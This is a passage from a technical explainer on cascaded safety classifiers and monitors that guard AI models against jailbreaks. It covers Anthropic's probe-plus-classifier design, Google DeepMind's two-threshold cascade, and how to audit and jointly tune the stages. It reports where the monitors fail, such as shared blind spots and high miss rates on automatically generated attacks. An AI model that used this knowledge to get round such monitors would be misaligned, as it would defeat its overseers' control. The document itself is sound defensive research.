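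Some of the shared errors may reflect disputed human ratings. Of Jev's 72 most confident errors on texts rated by several people, 62 were on texts where the raters disagreed. Shared training data may also contribute, since a model related to one of the fallback models had labelled some of the Decider's training examples. Rao and Callison-Burch could not separate these causes.

People and classifiers can share errors too. In a study commissioned by Anthropic, 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command among ordinary permission requests. Auto mode blocked 937 of these commands and the testers blocked 143, but the testers blocked only six that auto mode allowed. Blocking a command if either objected would raise recall from 89.0% to only 89.6%, compared with 90.5% if their errors were independent.

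In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, Karne (2026) finds that monitors tend to miss the same requests as the model they protect, and that stacking monitors helps little at a fixed false-positive rate.

### Cascades at Anthropic and Google

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe Anthropic's defence against jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. It is meant to stop help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A probe monitors every exchange and sends suspicious ones to a classifier built on a small Claude model. If z is each stage's raw score, the final score for these exchanges is

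0.55 × z(probe) + 0.45 × z(classifier)

In a trial on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the classifier. The full system would have refused 0.05% of requests. The table compares this system with three earlier designs. Costs are relative to the oldest design, and the vulnerability rate is the number of serious jailbreaks per 1,000 attempts by hired testers.

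| System | Computing cost | Vulnerability rate | Requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 0.019 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150% | 0.009 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two classifiers | 27.8% | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| Probe followed by a classifier | 3.5% | 0.005 | 0.050% |

A cascade's average cost per request is

first-stage cost + share passed on × second-stage cost

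In the cascade of two classifiers, the first stage uses about a third as much compute as the second and passes on 10% of traffic, so the cascade uses 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 times the compute of running the second stage on everything. A probe uses almost no compute, so a cascade that starts with a probe and passes on 5.5% of traffic brings the total down to about 0.055. That is roughly an eightfold saving over the two-classifier cascade, which matches what Cunningham and colleagues report.

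The evidence on security is less precise. The lowest vulnerability rate is based on one serious jailbreak in 198,000 attempts. Its 95% confidence interval extends to 0.028 per thousand attempts, which is above the oldest system's rate.

The refusal rate also applies only to that model and period. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that Fable 5 launched with safeguards that blocked almost all biology requests and sent them to a less capable model. An August 2026 update reduced these diversions by about 85% in Anthropic's tests.

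Google DeepMind's cascade uses two thresholds. It clears prompts that score below the lower one, flags those that score above the upper one, and sends the rest to a language model. The table compares the error rates of the selected probe and Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of the language models that Kramár and colleagues tested as a second stage. These rates were measured on test prompts and are not refusal rates in use.

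| Error | Probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short prompts wrongly flagged | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless security questions wrongly flagged | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Short attack requests missed | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Known jailbreaks missed | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Automatically generated attacks missed | 42.5% | 20.7% |

The two classifiers have different weaknesses, so a cascade could improve on both. A cascade that called Flash on about 8% of prompts had a lower overall error than either classifier alone. Kramár and colleagues also report that a cascade can beat Flash at about one-fiftieth of its cost. But the error bars are wide and mostly overlap, so the saving is clearer than the gain in accuracy.

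### Auditing what the cascade clears

Developers can estimate how much a cascade misses by labelling a random sample of the requests it clears, just as they check a data filter's discards. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) applies this method to a system that checks medical claims. A second model reviewed 300 accepted claims and disagreed with 11. A clinical expert then judged those 11 and 89 chosen at random from the other 289, without seeing either model's verdict. The estimate uses inverse-probability weighting, so each of the 89 counts as 289/89, or about 3.2, claims.

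Here too, a small sample reveals little when harmful requests are rare. In the earlier example, where one request in 1,000 is harmful, the first stage clears about one harmful request for every 4,700 requests it clears in total. A random sample of 3,000 cleared requests would contain no harmful ones 53% of the time. Finding none would not rule out that the first stage misses half of all harmful requests.

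Developers can find more misses by sampling heavily just below the threshold and weighting the results. They still need some samples from the lowest scores, because a confident mistake may score far below the threshold. Adding the audited requests to the second stage's training data would also give it examples that the first stage had filtered out.

Where to audit next depends on whether missed cases or false positives cause more of the bias. In *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026), a language model labelled job postings for a statistical analysis. Audits of 650 postings suggested that missed cases caused 91% of the resulting bias (90% interval: 57% to 99%), so the method directed the next audit to unflagged postings. A small audit can misdirect the next one by misestimating this share. In a simulation where misses caused 12% of the bias, the estimate was 45% from an audit of 400 records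 and 21% from an audit of 1,500.

### Tuning and training the stages together

Developers who tune each stage separately may find that the cascade's recall is lower than they expected. Two independent stages with 90% recall each have a combined recall of 81%, so reaching 90% overall requires about 95% from each. If the scores of harmful and harmless requests are normally distributed with equal spread, lowering both thresholds to reach 95% recall raises each stage's false-positive rate from 5% to 9.8%. The cascade would then wrongly flag about 1% of harmless requests, compared with 5% for a single classifier with the same overall recall.

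Joint tuning measures the errors of the whole cascade instead of assuming that its stages err independently. Kramár and colleagues search for good pairs of thresholds on validation data. *Calibrate-Then-Delegate* (2026) limits either the cascade's safety errors or how often it calls the expensive model, then optimizes the other. As with any search for the best setting, developers should measure the chosen cascade's performance on fresh data.

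Passing on a classifier's score keeps information that a yes-or-no verdict loses. With the same normal distributions and independent errors, a system that averaged both scores for every request could catch 91% of harmful requests while wrongly flagging 0.25% of harmless ones. Requiring both classifiers to flag a request catches only 81% at the same false-positive rate. In a cascade, a lenient first threshold keeps most of this benefit, but averaging can't recover harmful requests that the first stage has already cleared.

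Training the stages on different data can reduce shared errors, but may introduce other gaps. In *Escalate or Close*, a cascade whose first stage was a set of rules not trained on attack data detected 97% of attacks of the type described above, compared with 19% and 79% with the trained first stages. But the rule-based cascade detected only 29% of attacks that bypassed a login, because the rules gave most of them the lowest possible score.

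Giving classifiers different inputs may help even when their training data are similar. Cunningham and colleagues trained their probe on labels from another classifier, yet the probe's scores were less closely related to the text classifier's scores than two text classifiers' scores were to each other. Combining the probe with a text classifier also stopped more jailbreaks than combining two text classifiers.

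Developers can measure shared errors by running every stage on the same labelled requests, including ones that the first stage would normally clear. If two classifiers each catch 90% of harmful requests, both will miss 1% of them if their errors are independent and 10% if their errors are fully shared. A measured share closer to 10% means that more of the errors are shared.
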